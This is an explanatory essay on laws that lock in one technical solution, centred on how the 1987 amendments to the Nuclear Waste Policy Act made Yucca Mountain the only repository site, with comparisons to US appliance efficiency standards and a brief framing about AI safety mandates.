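# Laws that fix one technical solution: how they fare when the evidence changes, and what this means for AI safety mandates

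## What it means for a law to lock in one solution

In December 1987 the United States Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a burial site for the country's most radioactive waste, and to stop work at every other candidate. No waste has gone there. In December 2026 the department picked Tennessee, Oklahoma and Utah to draft agreements for new sites, but StateImpact Oklahoma reported in *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) that the plan still could not take shape without legislation.

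Statutory lock-in occurs when a law passed by a legislature names one technical means or one site, excludes the alternatives, and lets only the legislature reopen the choice. It can happen in any technical field, not just nuclear waste, because lawmakers can require either a result or a particular method. Lawmakers now face that choice for artificial intelligence (AI), where safety methods are new enough that any one of them may turn out not to work.

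The wording of the 1987 law meets all three conditions. The U.S. Code's *Site characterization* section directs the Secretary of Energy to carry out geological investigation "at the Yucca Mountain site", and the *Redirection of Nuclear Waste Program* section gave the Secretary 90 days to end site-specific work everywhere else. If the Secretary finds the mountain unsuitable, the work must stop, and within six months Congress must receive a report with recommendations, "including the need for new legislative authority". The Secretary gets no power to try another place. An administration can still stop the chosen solution by withholding money, but that doesn't make any other solution lawful. The Obama administration's budget proposals for 2011 and 2012 contained no money for Yucca Mountain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Closing Yucca Mountain* (2012).

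### Why a statute changes more slowly than an agency rule

In the United States, a bill becomes a statute when both chambers of Congress pass it in the same words and the President signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Agencies set most of the technical detail, using delegated power, which is authority from Congress to change specified details by rule. For example, under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 (EPCA), the Department of Energy limits how much energy a refrigerator or a stove may use. The department has only the discretion the statute gives it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in an August 2026 opinion on stoves that a new standard must bring the largest gain in efficiency that is technologically feasible and economically justified, and that Congress listed seven factors for judging economic justification.

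To change a rule, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version, which people harmed by it can challenge in court. The court overturned the stove rule in that same case because the department had not followed the notice-and-comment procedure, as the heating-fuel trade group NEFI reported in *Court Of Appeals Overturns Biden DOE Rule On Appliances* (2026). But the agency can change a rule without a vote in Congress, and EPCA requires it to review its standards regularly. Within six years of issuing a final standard, the department must either propose an amended one or publish a finding that the existing one needs no change. After such a finding, it must review the standard again within three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025).

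Congress has no such timetable. An amendment needs time on a crowded calendar, the approval of both chambers and the President's signature, and it can fail at each step. Even with strong support from the President, a law that overhauled environmental permitting in 2026 took senior senators on two committees a full two-year Congress to negotiate. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), the negotiators released their compromise text on September 30, and other senators filed more than 170 further amendments. The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 32 on November 19, and the House followed on December 1.

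The agency route can be slow, and rules can change with elections. In May 2025 the Department of Energy proposed rescinding appliance standards, and it was still considering the proposals eighteen months later (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States*). The first Trump administration changed the appliance programme in 2020, the Biden administration reversed the changes, and the second Trump administration has proposed similar ones again (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*).

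### Five grades of lock-in

Writers on regulation distinguish performance standards, which set a result and leave the means open, from design standards, which prescribe the means, such as a device, material or procedure. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) classify a limit on car emissions as a performance standard and an order to fit a specific type of catalytic converter as a design standard. Following Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, they place real rules on a spectrum between the two, depending on how much discretion the regulated party keeps.

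That spectrum doesn't show who can change the method once the law is in force. A five-step scale can show that as well. The example clauses in this table are invented, and all aim to keep bacteria out of tap water.

| Grade | Invented clause | Who can change the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the result is fixed | "Tap water shall contain no detectable *E. coli* in any 100-millilitre sample." | The water company, at any time |
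| 2. An agency picks the method | "Water companies shall disinfect tap water by the method that the Agency prescribes by rule." | The agency, by a new rule |
| 3. A method is named, but equivalents count | "Water companies shall disinfect tap water with chlorine, or by any method that they show to the Agency to be as effective." | The water company, with proof |
| 4. A method is named, and only a waiver or expiry gives relief | "Water companies shall disinfect tap water with chlorine. The Agency may suspend this duty for a company for up to one year. This section expires in 2040." | The legislature; the agency can only suspend |
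| 5. One method is named, and work on others is barred | "Water companies shall disinfect tap water with chlorine. No agency shall fund or test any other method." | The legislature |

Under the grade 1 clause, a company that prefers ultraviolet light can install it right away. Under grade 2, the company must use the method the agency has chosen, but the agency can change that choice. Grade 3 has an equivalence clause, which accepts any other method shown to do as well as the named one. In practice, this gives firms less freedom than it appears to. Montgomery and colleagues note that firms must bear the cost and uncertainty of finding an alternative, and they doubt that such clauses produce as much innovation as a true performance standard would.

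Grade 4 offers relief from a requirement but allows no substitute for it. A waiver is a power to suspend the requirement for a time or for particular parties, and a sunset clause ends the requirement on a set date unless the legislature renews it. While the requirement lasts, neither provision makes ultraviolet light an acceptable way to comply. Grade 4 therefore already meets the three conditions of statutory lock-in, even though it offers relief.

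Grade 5 adds an exclusivity clause, which forbids work on, or money for, any alternative. The nuclear waste law is in this grade. Besides closing the other sites, Congress gave the Secretary six months to phase out all funding for research into disposing of the waste in granite and similar rock, and it barred site work on a second repository without its specific authorization and funding. Unlike a mandate alone, an exclusivity clause ends the studies that could have shown that a better choice exists, so a legislature that later wants to reopen the matter has less to compare the old choice with.

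### Four things that resemble it

Economists used the term "lock-in" first, with a different meaning. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. A small early lead, possibly gained through luck, improves the leading technology, which attracts more adopters and improves it further. The economy can end up on a path that is not the most efficient and is hard to change with ordinary taxes and subsidies. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, presented the history of the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, as an example. The US Navy adopted the design early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time rival designs, which Cowan's account treats as superior, were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead for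 them to catch up.

Nobody had forbidden rival designs, though. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 the company TerraPower had a permit for a sodium-cooled reactor and expected to begin construction within weeks. TerraPower had needed engineers, money and a regulator's approval, but no one had to repeal a law requiring light water. By contrast, according to the same report, nuclear experts had told lawmakers that new ways of recycling waste would require Congress to modify the waste statute. One new reactor does not end the dominance of light water, and market lock-in can last for generations, but an investor can challenge it without needing a legislature to act.

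Some sceptics in that literature reserve "lock-in" for bad outcomes. An essay on FindLaw limits the term to cases where something better exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. Statutory lock-in does not imply a bad outcome. A law can lock in the best available method, and the lock-in does little harm as long as that method remains the best.

Technology-forcing targets are a second related kind of rule. Regulators set a goal so strict that, in a phrase Montgomery and colleagues quote, "no current, available, or off-the-shelf technology can meet" it. They are betting that industry will invent a way to meet the goal, but they accept any invention that does. These targets are therefore grade 1, however strict they are.

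A law that bans one solution still allows the others. Bans lock in a solution only when they rule out every alternative to it.

A fourth related kind of clause forbids weakening a standard. EPCA has one, usually known as the anti-backsliding or anti-rollback provision, and Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* prints its text. The Department of Energy may not issue an amended standard that raises a product's allowed energy use or lowers its required efficiency. How much this blocks is disputed. The department argued in 2025 that it could undo any tightening it had added to the levels Congress originally set. But as Legal Planet points out, the provision also covers products that the department itself added to the list, for which Congress set no level. An earlier Second Circuit decision, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, also weighs against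 the department, because the court held that a standard binds the department once it is published.

If the Second Circuit is right, only Congress can loosen an appliance standard. The provision then meets the condition about the legislature but not the one about naming a means, because manufacturers may use any device they like to meet a standard. *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards* (Dalban, 2026) describes a Senate bill that could repeal existing standards.

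### What can change, and what fragility means

When a law names a method, such as chlorinating drinking water, the evidence, feasibility, and acceptance of that method can all change. Evidence is what is known about the method, and researchers might find that chlorine leaves a harmful residue. Feasibility is whether anyone can build or run it, which a chlorine shortage could prevent. Acceptance is whether the people affected are willing to use it. Residents might refuse to drink chlorinated water even if the chemistry is sound and chlorine is plentiful.

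Whether a site is technically suitable and whether local people will accept it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The search for a new nuclear waste site shows the difference. Tennessee officials told the Department of Energy that the area they were considering had "conducive geology". In the autumn of 2026, commissioners in Rhea, Clay and Morgan, three of the counties under examination, voted against the project, according to *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (WPLN News, 2026). The officials' claim is only an applicant's early assessment, but even a perfect geological study would not have resolved the commissioners' objections. In *Trump Nuclear State Outreach Plan Surfaces Old Waste Hurdle* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Ross Matzkin-Bridger of the Nuclear Scaling Initiative called community buy-in the biggest piece of the whole effort.

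The distinction also matters for drafting, since a provision that works for one kind of change may be useless for another. A waiver suits a temporary chlorine shortage but is a poor response to the discovery that chlorine does not work, because suspending the duty to chlorinate leaves people with untreated water.

Fragility is how much worse a law performs when evidence, feasibility or acceptance changes, compared with a law that left the means open. Some invented numbers make this exact. Suppose that a chlorine-only law gets clean water from 98 of every 100 water systems, and a results-only law from 95, because inspectors find a chlorine tank easier to check than a thousand samples. Then a strain of bacteria that survives chlorine spreads. The chlorine-only law drops to 70, while the results-only law drops to 90, since most companies switch to something else. Write *N* for the performance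 of the law that names a method and *O* for that of the open law, with 0 for before the change and 1 for after:

fragility = (*N*₀ − *N*₁) − (*O*₀ − *O*₁) = (98 − 70) − (95 − 90) = 23 points.

The chlorine-only law was the better of the two until the change, but it was still fragile. A law requiring a method that never worked would be bad, but not fragile in this sense. Because the grade describes a law's text rather than what happens to its results, we need to look at cases to find out whether laws with higher grades are more fragile.

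### Two hard cases for the definition

Some laws name no device, but only one device can satisfy them. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a court remarked that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring cars to have lights. Montgomery and colleagues answer that infrared equipment may one day be cheaper than lamps, and only the rule about seeing would let a carmaker use it.

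In a current example, the Department of Energy set efficiency standards in 2023 for home furnaces and commercial water heaters that in effect ban every non-condensing model, which does not recover the heat held in the water vapour of its exhaust. Gas producers say such models make up about 55 percent of the market for natural gas furnaces, according to E&E News' *Trump admin asks Supreme Court to scrap Biden energy efficiency regs*. Replacing one could require expensive alterations, because condensing units do not usually vent through a traditional vertical chimney, according to Utility Dive. Critics sued, arguing that EPCA bars standards that remove a performance characteristic from the market. The appeals court ruled that venting is not a performance characteristic and upheld the standards in November 2025. On June 8, 2026, the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the lower court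 to reconsider in light of the government's changed position, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

The furnace rule is written as a performance standard, but in effect it prescribes a device, at least until someone reaches the same efficiency another way. A 1977 US air-pollution law did much the same with scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of power-station smoke. The right test of whether a law names a means is therefore whether a second means can comply in practice, whatever the wording. The furnace rule is not statutory lock-in so far, because a new administration and the courts have reopened the question without a vote in Congress. But if the standards survive in court and the Second Circuit's reading of the anti-rollback provision holds, the department will be unable to loosen them, and only Congress could allow the other furnaces again.

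A law can also fix what is measured while leaving the device open. EPCA lets the Department of Energy limit the energy that appliances use and, for showerheads, faucets, toilets and urinals, the water. In *Louisiana v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the Fifth Circuit concluded that the department has no power to limit the water used by dishwashers and washing machines, because Congress listed only those four products when it added water to the statute in 1992. A dishwasher maker can still save energy with any design, which is grade 1. But on the court's reading, the statute names energy, excludes water, and leaves only Congress able to add it, so all three conditions hold for the measure, though none holds for the machine. If drought made water the scarcer resource, makers' freedom of design would not help much, because a machine could waste water and still comply.

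How firmly a law locks in a solution therefore usually has to be judged separately for each part of the law. The economist David Hemenway, whom Montgomery and colleagues follow, divides a performance standard into a requirement (the quality wanted), a criterion (the number that stands for it) and a test (the way of checking). A legislature can leave the choice of device open and still fix the criterion or the test. US export law once fixed a criterion when it sorted computers by calculating speed. Tests in particular need constant revision. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to let engine makers choose how to cut nitrogen oxides, and refining the emissions test took decades and many added requirements. Had Congress written an early version of that test into the statute, each revision would have needed a vote of both chambers.

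## How the 1987 law made Yucca Mountain the only site

Nuclear power stations run on uranium fuel, which comes out of the reactor after a few years as spent fuel, still intensely radioactive. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel to recover plutonium, as the US weapons programme did, leaving a highly radioactive residue. In the U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982* (1983), "high-level radioactive waste" covers this residue. The Act also deals with spent fuel, and people commonly call both high-level waste.

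A geological repository is a mine built to hold this waste. Workers seal the waste in canisters, place them in tunnels hundreds of metres down, and eventually close the mine for good. For thousands of years afterwards, the rock and the canisters have to keep groundwater from carrying radioactive material to people. Every country that has settled on a long-term strategy has chosen this method, according to the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository*. In the United States, choosing a site has been harder than choosing the method.

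The 1982 Act required the Department of Energy (DOE) to nominate at least five sites for a nuclear waste repository and recommend three to the President for "site characterization", which includes sinking shafts and testing the rock at depth. The President would then recommend one site to Congress by March 31, 1987, and DOE would ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, for permission to build there. DOE would repeat the process for a second repository, with at least three new sites among the nominees. Lawmakers expected one repository in the West and one in the East, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Compromise on nuclear waste*.

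Reactor owners paid for the programme through a fee on nuclear electricity, which went into the Nuclear Waste Fund. In return, DOE contracted to begin taking their waste by January 31, 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2009).

### How the Department of Energy ranked the sites

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) identified nine possible sites in six states in February 1983 but did not recommend its three finalists until May 1986, almost seventeen months after the statutory deadline. Its *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) describes how it chose them.

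Its analysts used multiattribute utility analysis, which scores each option on many objectives and combines the scores into one number. Two objectives covered radioactive releases in the first 10,000 years after the repository closed and in the following 90,000 years. Fourteen more covered the years before closure: eight on health and safety, three on the environment, one on social and economic effects and two on costs.

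| Site | Rock | Overall rank | Rank before closure, ignoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff (compacted volcanic ash) | 1 | 2 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 2 | 4 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 3 | 3 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 4 | 5 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt (solidified lava) | 5 | 1 |

The analysts expected every site to work very well after closure, scoring all five between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100. Even Hanford, which had the highest expected releases, was at 0.2 percent of the federal limit. Because the sites barely differed on long-term safety, the estimated cost of building the repository and transporting the waste largely decided the overall ranking.

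DOE picked Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, although Hanford had ranked last. It argued that its cost estimates were preliminary and that its own guidelines gave cost little weight. It also wanted three kinds of rock, as "insurance against deficiencies or failure common to all sites of a particular rock type". Some environmentalists thought the real reasons were political, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Waste Siting* (1987). The insurance argument is sound whatever DOE's motives, since a hidden flaw in salt would have counted against all three salt sites.

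The near-perfect safety scores were predictions made from limited data. Congress had told DOE to rely on existing information at this stage, and to drill new holes only if that information proved inadequate. Site characterization, which was supposed to check the predictions, had not begun.

### Why Congress cut the comparison short

On May 28, 1986, DOE announced the three western finalists and called off the search in the East. It said the country was unlikely to need a second repository, given trends in the nuclear industry. Others attributed the decision to that autumn's congressional races in eastern states. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), in the trade newsletter *The Radioactive Exchange*, warned in its headline that the decision endangered the whole programme.

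Western members of Congress, who had accepted a repository on the understanding that the East would get one too, cut the programme's budget and secured a one-year moratorium on digging exploratory shafts. The estimated cost of characterizing a site had risen from less than $100 million in the early 1980s to about $1 billion, the journalist Luther Carter reported in *US Nuclear Waste Program at an Impasse* (Resources, 1987).

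Congress considered two proposals for changing the site search. Representative Morris Udall of Arizona, a principal architect of the 1982 Act, introduced a bill in July 1987 to halt site work and create a study commission and an office to negotiate with possible hosts, according to The Radioactive Exchange's *New Udall Bill Halts HLW Program, Sets Up Study, Negotiator Process* (1987). Senators J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana and James McClure of Idaho wanted DOE to study one site at a time and to pay the host state generously.

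The Senate backed Johnston and McClure's plan 63 to 30 in November, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. Under it, DOE would choose by January 1989 which of the three western sites to study. Johnston argued that this would save the $4 billion that tests at the other two would have cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Plan for Single Nuclear Waste Dump*. That is $2 billion per site, twice Carter's figure, so the saving was probably exaggerated, though still large.

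In December, House and Senate negotiators met behind closed doors and went further, writing Yucca Mountain into the law themselves. Representative Al Swift of Washington, who was glad that Hanford had escaped, admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the deal was a "brutal dealing with the state of Nevada" (*Nevada May Get Nuclear Waste Dump*, 1987). He worried that Washington could be next "when somebody decides to gang up on a small state". A spokesman for Nevada Senator Jacob Hecht described the state as sparsely populated and "not politically powerful". Texas, by contrast, had the Speaker of the House, Jim Wright, and Senator Lloyd Bentsen (Rasp, *Nuclear Nevada*, 1988).

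According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2012), the compromise went into a 2,100-page spending bill that both chambers passed in the early hours of December 22 and President Reagan signed that day. Members who disliked the nuclear provisions would have had to vote against the whole budget package to stop them.

### The case for choosing one site

The other states could impose the choice because Nevada was weak, but there were also good arguments for it. Yucca Mountain stood at the edge of the government's nuclear weapons test site, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Little rain fell there, and the repository would sit above the water table, so water was less likely to reach the canisters. Some of the rock contained zeolites, minerals that can filter impurities out of water. Noel Trask of the US Geological Survey told the Monitor that Yucca Mountain was geologically the most favourable of the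 three western sites.

The alternatives had obvious drawbacks. The Texas site lay beneath the Ogallala aquifer, the region's main groundwater supply, and Hanford was next to the Columbia River. Carter argued that the 1982 process made the politics worse because each stage of nomination and selection gave several states a new reason to fight. Udall, whose own bill had lost, called the compromise a common-sense way to break the impasse.

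DOE's analysis also gave this view some support. If all five sites were almost certain to meet the safety limit, spending another $2 billion to compare three of them might seem wasteful. But that depends on the predictions being right, which the studies were meant to test.

People already had specific doubts about Yucca Mountain. Carl Johnson, a Nevada official, said faults at the site might produce an earthquake of magnitude six or seven. Project scientists expected water to creep slowly through pores in the rock, but some of Nevada's consultants thought it might run quickly through fractures. NRC staff warned that studying a single site could leave the country with a site that could not be licensed. Makhijani (1989) called the decision "a risky course" and rejected the urgency behind it.

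Most of these arguments support studying Yucca Mountain first, but they do not show that Congress had to name it in a statute. The Senate's plan would also have saved the cost of simultaneous studies, while leaving the choice of site to DOE. Naming the mountain added a guarantee to Texas and Washington that DOE would not resume its search there without another act of Congress.

### What each provision closed

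Section 113 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act originally required the Secretary of Energy to study candidate sites "located in various geologic media". In 1987, Congress replaced those words with "at the Yucca Mountain site" (U.S. Congress, *Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982*, compiled with amendments, 2023).

Section 10172 of the U.S. Code required DOE to end site-specific work by March 21, 1988, at the other candidate sites for the first repository, in Texas and Washington. The only exception was reclamation, or repairing the land.

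Reporters disagreed about whether DOE could ever return to either place. The Los Angeles Times reported that the negotiators had ruled out both unless Congress specifically approved them, even if Yucca Mountain failed. Rasp wrote that nothing in the Act prohibited DOE from resuming work there. The Act contains no explicit ban, but it ordered the work to stop and authorized characterization only in Nevada, so the Times's account better describes the practical effect.

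Congress also deleted two provisions that had allowed for replacement sites. One had let the Secretary keep screening other places after recommending the three finalists. The other had given the President a year to recommend another site if a state's objection defeated one. The notes to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title include the second provision's wording.

Section 10172a barred site work on a second repository without Congress's approval, and it put off the Secretary's report on whether the country needed one until 2007 at the earliest. It ended existing research on granite and similar rock but did not rule out sites in such rock. If DOE ever considered them, the Secretary had to weigh extra factors, such as how close the sites were to public drinking water.

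The 1982 Act had already limited the first repository to 70,000 tonnes of waste until a second one opened. This limit was temporary while the law required DOE to look for a second site, but once Congress stopped that search, it had no end date. By 2009 DOE expected 122,100 tonnes in total, which left 52,100 tonnes with no authorized destination even if Yucca Mountain opened on schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE believed that all 122,100 tonnes would physically fit in the mountain.

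Congress authorized one federal facility, known as monitored retrievable storage, to hold waste until the repository was ready. But DOE could not start building it until the NRC had authorized construction at Yucca Mountain. Congress also cancelled DOE's choice of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the facility. People in Tennessee had feared that "temporary" storage would become permanent, and the link to the repository gave any future host some protection against that. The link also meant that a delay at Yucca Mountain would delay the storage facility. In December 1987 planners already expected the repository to open in 2003, five years after DOE was due to begin collecting waste.

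DOE could spend the Nuclear Waste Fund only on activities and facilities that Congress had authorized. After 1987, the authorized facilities were Yucca Mountain and the storage site tied to it. However long reactor owners paid into the fund, DOE could not use the money to prepare another repository.

The 1982 Act required DOE's environmental impact statement to analyse at least three candidate sites. The 1987 amendments excused both DOE and the NRC from considering any site except Yucca Mountain, so the official record no longer had to show whether another site would be better.

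Congress left some research open. It kept a section on alternative methods of permanent disposal, and the amended Act also contains one on burial beneath the seabed. The law created an Office of the Nuclear Waste Negotiator, an idea from Udall's bill, but also provided for closing it. In 2009, however, the Congressional Research Service found that the law included no alternative repository to Yucca Mountain and no backup plan if the project stopped.

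### Was the duty to return to Congress a real way out?

The Secretary could declare Yucca Mountain unsuitable at any time. DOE would then have to stop work, report to Congress within six months, remove any radioactive material, restore the land and suspend benefit payments to Nevada. Congress also created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, whose eleven members would evaluate the scientific validity of DOE's work. These provisions, together with the NRC's power to refuse a licence, offered some protection against the worst outcome, burying waste in a place that would leak.

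The 1987 law did little to help the country find another site. Under the 1982 Act, DOE could abandon one finalist and continue studying the other two. After 1987, abandoning Yucca Mountain would end the only site study in progress. An unfavourable finding would therefore have much more serious consequences for DOE, which was responsible both for judging the mountain and for delivering a repository.

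The law also gave Congress no deadline for acting on the Secretary's report, so there was no time limit for replacing the project. If Nevada objected to the site, however, Congress had 90 days to override the objection.

The duty to report also applied only if the Secretary found the site unsuitable, which would normally mean that the evidence had changed. The Act no longer required the President to suggest another site if Nevada's objection prevailed. Congress provided no new money for the project after fiscal year 2010, yet the Act still named Yucca Mountain nine years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2019).

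DOE had taken more than three years after the 1982 Act became law to choose three finalists, and Carter thought characterization might run for five years or more before showing that a site was unacceptable. At that pace, a new search would have taken more than eight years to show whether a replacement site worked, even if Congress had acted immediately.

Before the amendments passed, Carter had suggested that DOE study a backup site in Nevada, chosen partly on the state's own criteria, without digging a shaft there at first. Since the shaft and tunnels accounted for much of the cost, this would have kept an alternative available for far less than a full second study. The proposal might have been hard to pass, because Nevada's governor opposed the whole idea and no other state wanted to be the backup. Still, Congress had options between three full studies and no alternative to Yucca Mountain.

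The 1987 law gave DOE a way to stop, but no other site to turn to. The Blue Ribbon Commission, which later reviewed the programme, similarly concluded that the process was inflexible and did not provide for another path, according to the summary on CURIE's *Yucca Mountain (YM)* page.

### Where the law falls on the five grades

The choice of site was the part of the law that reached grade 5. The Senate's version would have been closer to grade 2 because it let DOE choose the site. The exclusivity clause stopped DOE from testing the salt in Deaf Smith County, but DOE could still fund research on disposal beneath the seabed.

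The canister was much less tightly controlled, close to grade 1. NRC rules at the time required the waste package to last at least 300 to 1,000 years, and DOE could choose the design. Carter thought a container like Sweden's planned copper canister, which might last hundreds of thousands of years, could make up for uncertainty about the rock. If the studies found a problem, engineers could design a stronger canister without asking Congress, but they could not move the waste to different rock.

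## What new findings did to the Yucca Mountain project

Scientists learned much more about Yucca Mountain over the next twenty years. The canisters, safety rules and timetable changed during that time, but the chosen site stayed the same.

### Signs of fast water in the rock

Much of the case for the mountain rested on the expectation that water would take thousands of years to move through it. In the mid-1990s DOE bored a roughly five-mile tunnel through the mountain, and scientists from DOE's own Los Alamos National Laboratory used it to test that expectation.

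They measured chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that dissolves in water and travels with it. Cosmic rays constantly produce traces of it, so rain has always carried a little. American nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s made far more by irradiating the chlorine in seawater, and the wind spread it around the world. If the salt in rock 300 metres down contains much more chlorine-36 than natural sources could have supplied, some of the water that carried it there must have fallen as rain after the tests began.

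In 1996 the Los Alamos team reported such levels at several places in the tunnel, mostly near faults. Some water had apparently run down cracks from the surface to the tunnel in less than fifty years. The team did not claim that most of the water moved this way, and a small amount of fast-moving water might matter little. But the result supported what Nevada's consultants had argued about fractures in 1987.

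DOE then asked the US Geological Survey and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to check the finding. They took new samples from the same stretch of tunnel and found no sign of bomb-test chlorine, while Los Alamos's own analyses still showed high levels in some samples. The laboratory method may explain part of the difference. Scientists crush the rock and soak it to extract the salt, but crushing it too finely releases ancient salt that contains almost no chlorine-36, which can hide a real signal. Contamination from the nearby weapons test site could also create a false signal. The Geological Survey's 2006 report on the study did not resolve the conflict.

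The dispute over chlorine-36 left open how much water seeped down to the level of the repository. In the 1980s the project assumed less than a millimetre a year. By the late 1990s its scientists, using several methods, had raised the estimate to several millimetres. The mountain was still dry compared with most places, but much less so than Congress had believed when it chose the site. Confidence in the water studies fell again in 2005, when DOE disclosed emails in which Geological Survey employees on the project had written about making up records. DOE had another laboratory redo the work on how much rain soaks in.

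### Why the design came to depend on metal

Early plans required the canister to last only several centuries, while the waste was hottest and most radioactive, and relied mainly on the rock after that. As estimates of seepage rose, DOE strengthened the metal. By the time it recommended the site in 2002, its design gave the canisters an outer shell of Alloy 22, a nickel-based metal that resists corrosion. A titanium cover called a drip shield would protect each row of canisters from falling water and rock. DOE planned to install the shields just before closing the repository, roughly a century after the first waste arrived, so the design relied on a future government to pay for them.

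Nevada's officials objected that the project now relied on metal for protection that the rock was supposed to provide. If that was true, the mountain had lost part of its advantage, since a good canister could also protect people at another site. DOE could reply that every serious repository design combines rock and metal, and that Sweden's plan depends heavily on its copper canister. But the comparison with Sweden is limited, because Swedish engineers intend to put their copper in wet rock that contains no oxygen, where copper corrodes extremely slowly. The tunnels at Yucca Mountain would lie above the water table, which had been an argument for the site, but they would therefore fill with air, and oxygen speeds up the breakdown of both spent fuel and most metals.

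There was also little direct evidence about how the metal would behave over the 10,000 years or more that DOE was relying on it, because Alloy 22 had existed for only about two decades. In 2003 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, the panel Congress had created to check DOE's science, warned that hot, salty moisture could eat holes in the canisters during the first thousand years or so. The board largely dropped this concern the next year, after DOE presented evidence that the harmful mixture of salts was unlikely to form in the tunnels.

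### How the rules changed

DOE's 1984 site-selection guidelines already disqualified any site where groundwater would probably take less than 1,000 years to travel from the rock around the waste to the "accessible environment", meaning the land surface or the groundwater beyond the site's boundary. The rule counted only paths likely to carry a significant amount of radioactive material.

The Los Alamos result did not trigger this rule by itself, because it concerned water reaching the repository and the rule concerned water leaving it. The amounts might also have been too small to count. But cracks that let water in quickly made it more plausible that water could also leave quickly. In 1998 environmental groups petitioned the Secretary of Energy to disqualify the mountain under the rule, but he did not.

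By then all three federal agencies responsible for the project were writing new rules. Congress had started the process in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write radiation standards for Yucca Mountain alone. One worry behind that order was that radioactive carbon-14 gas could escape upward through the dry, cracked rock. EPA's general standard capped the total radioactive material a repository could release, and Yucca Mountain might have exceeded the cap for carbon-14 even though the gas would thin out in the atmosphere and give any one person a tiny dose. The old rule may well have been at fault here, because it could have disqualified a site over a negligible danger.

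The 1992 Act required the NRC to bring its licensing rules into line with EPA's new standards. In December 1996, before either agency had acted, DOE proposed its own new test for the mountain, according to its revised proposal, *General Guidelines for the Recommendation of Sites for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (1999). Nevada officials, EPA and the Technical Review Board had criticized the 1996 draft for leaving out essential details of how DOE would judge the site. DOE conceded that the critics had a point and wrote the fuller 1999 version.

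EPA finished its standards in June 2001, the NRC followed on November 2, and DOE published its final rule on November 14. DOE kept the 1984 guidelines, known as Part 960, only for the preliminary screening of candidate sites, and it wrote a new Part 963 for judging Yucca Mountain. The 1,000-year rule could still disqualify a new candidate site, but the 1987 law had left DOE with none to screen.

| What the rules covered | Rules from the 1980s, for any site | Rules of 2001, for Yucca Mountain only |
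|---|---|---|
| Groundwater travel time | DOE: disqualified if probably under 1,000 years | No separate limit |
| Life of the canister | NRC: at least 300 to 1,000 years | No separate limit |
| Overall safety | EPA: a cap on total releases over 10,000 years | EPA: a cap on one person's yearly dose over 10,000 years |
| Where the overall limit applied | No more than 5 km from the waste | About 18 km away |

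The new rules kept some separate tests. EPA limited groundwater contamination as well as the overall dose, and the NRC required DOE to use both natural and engineered barriers and to describe what each contributed. But neither agency specified how much of the protection had to come from the rock.

### The case for judging the whole system

The National Academy of Sciences, whose advice Congress had told EPA to follow, supported much of this change. In its 1995 report, it recommended judging the repository by the risk to people living nearby. It warned that separate requirements for each part of the repository could produce a worse design, because safety depends on how much radiation reaches people.

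DOE planned to use total system performance assessment, which links a series of computer models. The first models estimate future rainfall and how much of it soaks in. Later ones estimate how much water drips into the tunnels, how fast the metal corrodes, how quickly the waste dissolves and how far it travels. The last one calculates the dose to a person who drinks the water. Analysts run the series hundreds of times with different plausible values and look at the spread of results.

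A single cut-off for how long water takes to leave a site can mislead. Suppose that at one site a few drops of water reach the boundary in 200 years, but almost none of the water ever touches the waste. At a second site, all the water takes 1,500 years to reach the boundary, but it soaks every canister on the way. A rule requiring at least 1,000 years would reject the first site and accept the second, even though people living near the second would receive a much larger dose of radiation.

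A cut-off has advantages too, because outsiders can check it more easily than a long chain of models, and a strong estimate for one part cannot offset a weakness in another. At Yucca Mountain the overall result depended heavily on predicted corrosion rates, so an error in those predictions could undo much of the benefit of assessing all the parts together.

DOE also gave legal reasons for the change in its *General Guidelines for the Recommendation of Sites for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2001). It pointed out that the 1982 Act explicitly let it modify the guidelines. Congress had designed them for comparing several sites, and after 1987 only one site was left. DOE argued too that its test had to match the rules the NRC would use to decide on a licence, because it read the Act as making the suitability decision largely a forecast of whether the NRC would grant one.

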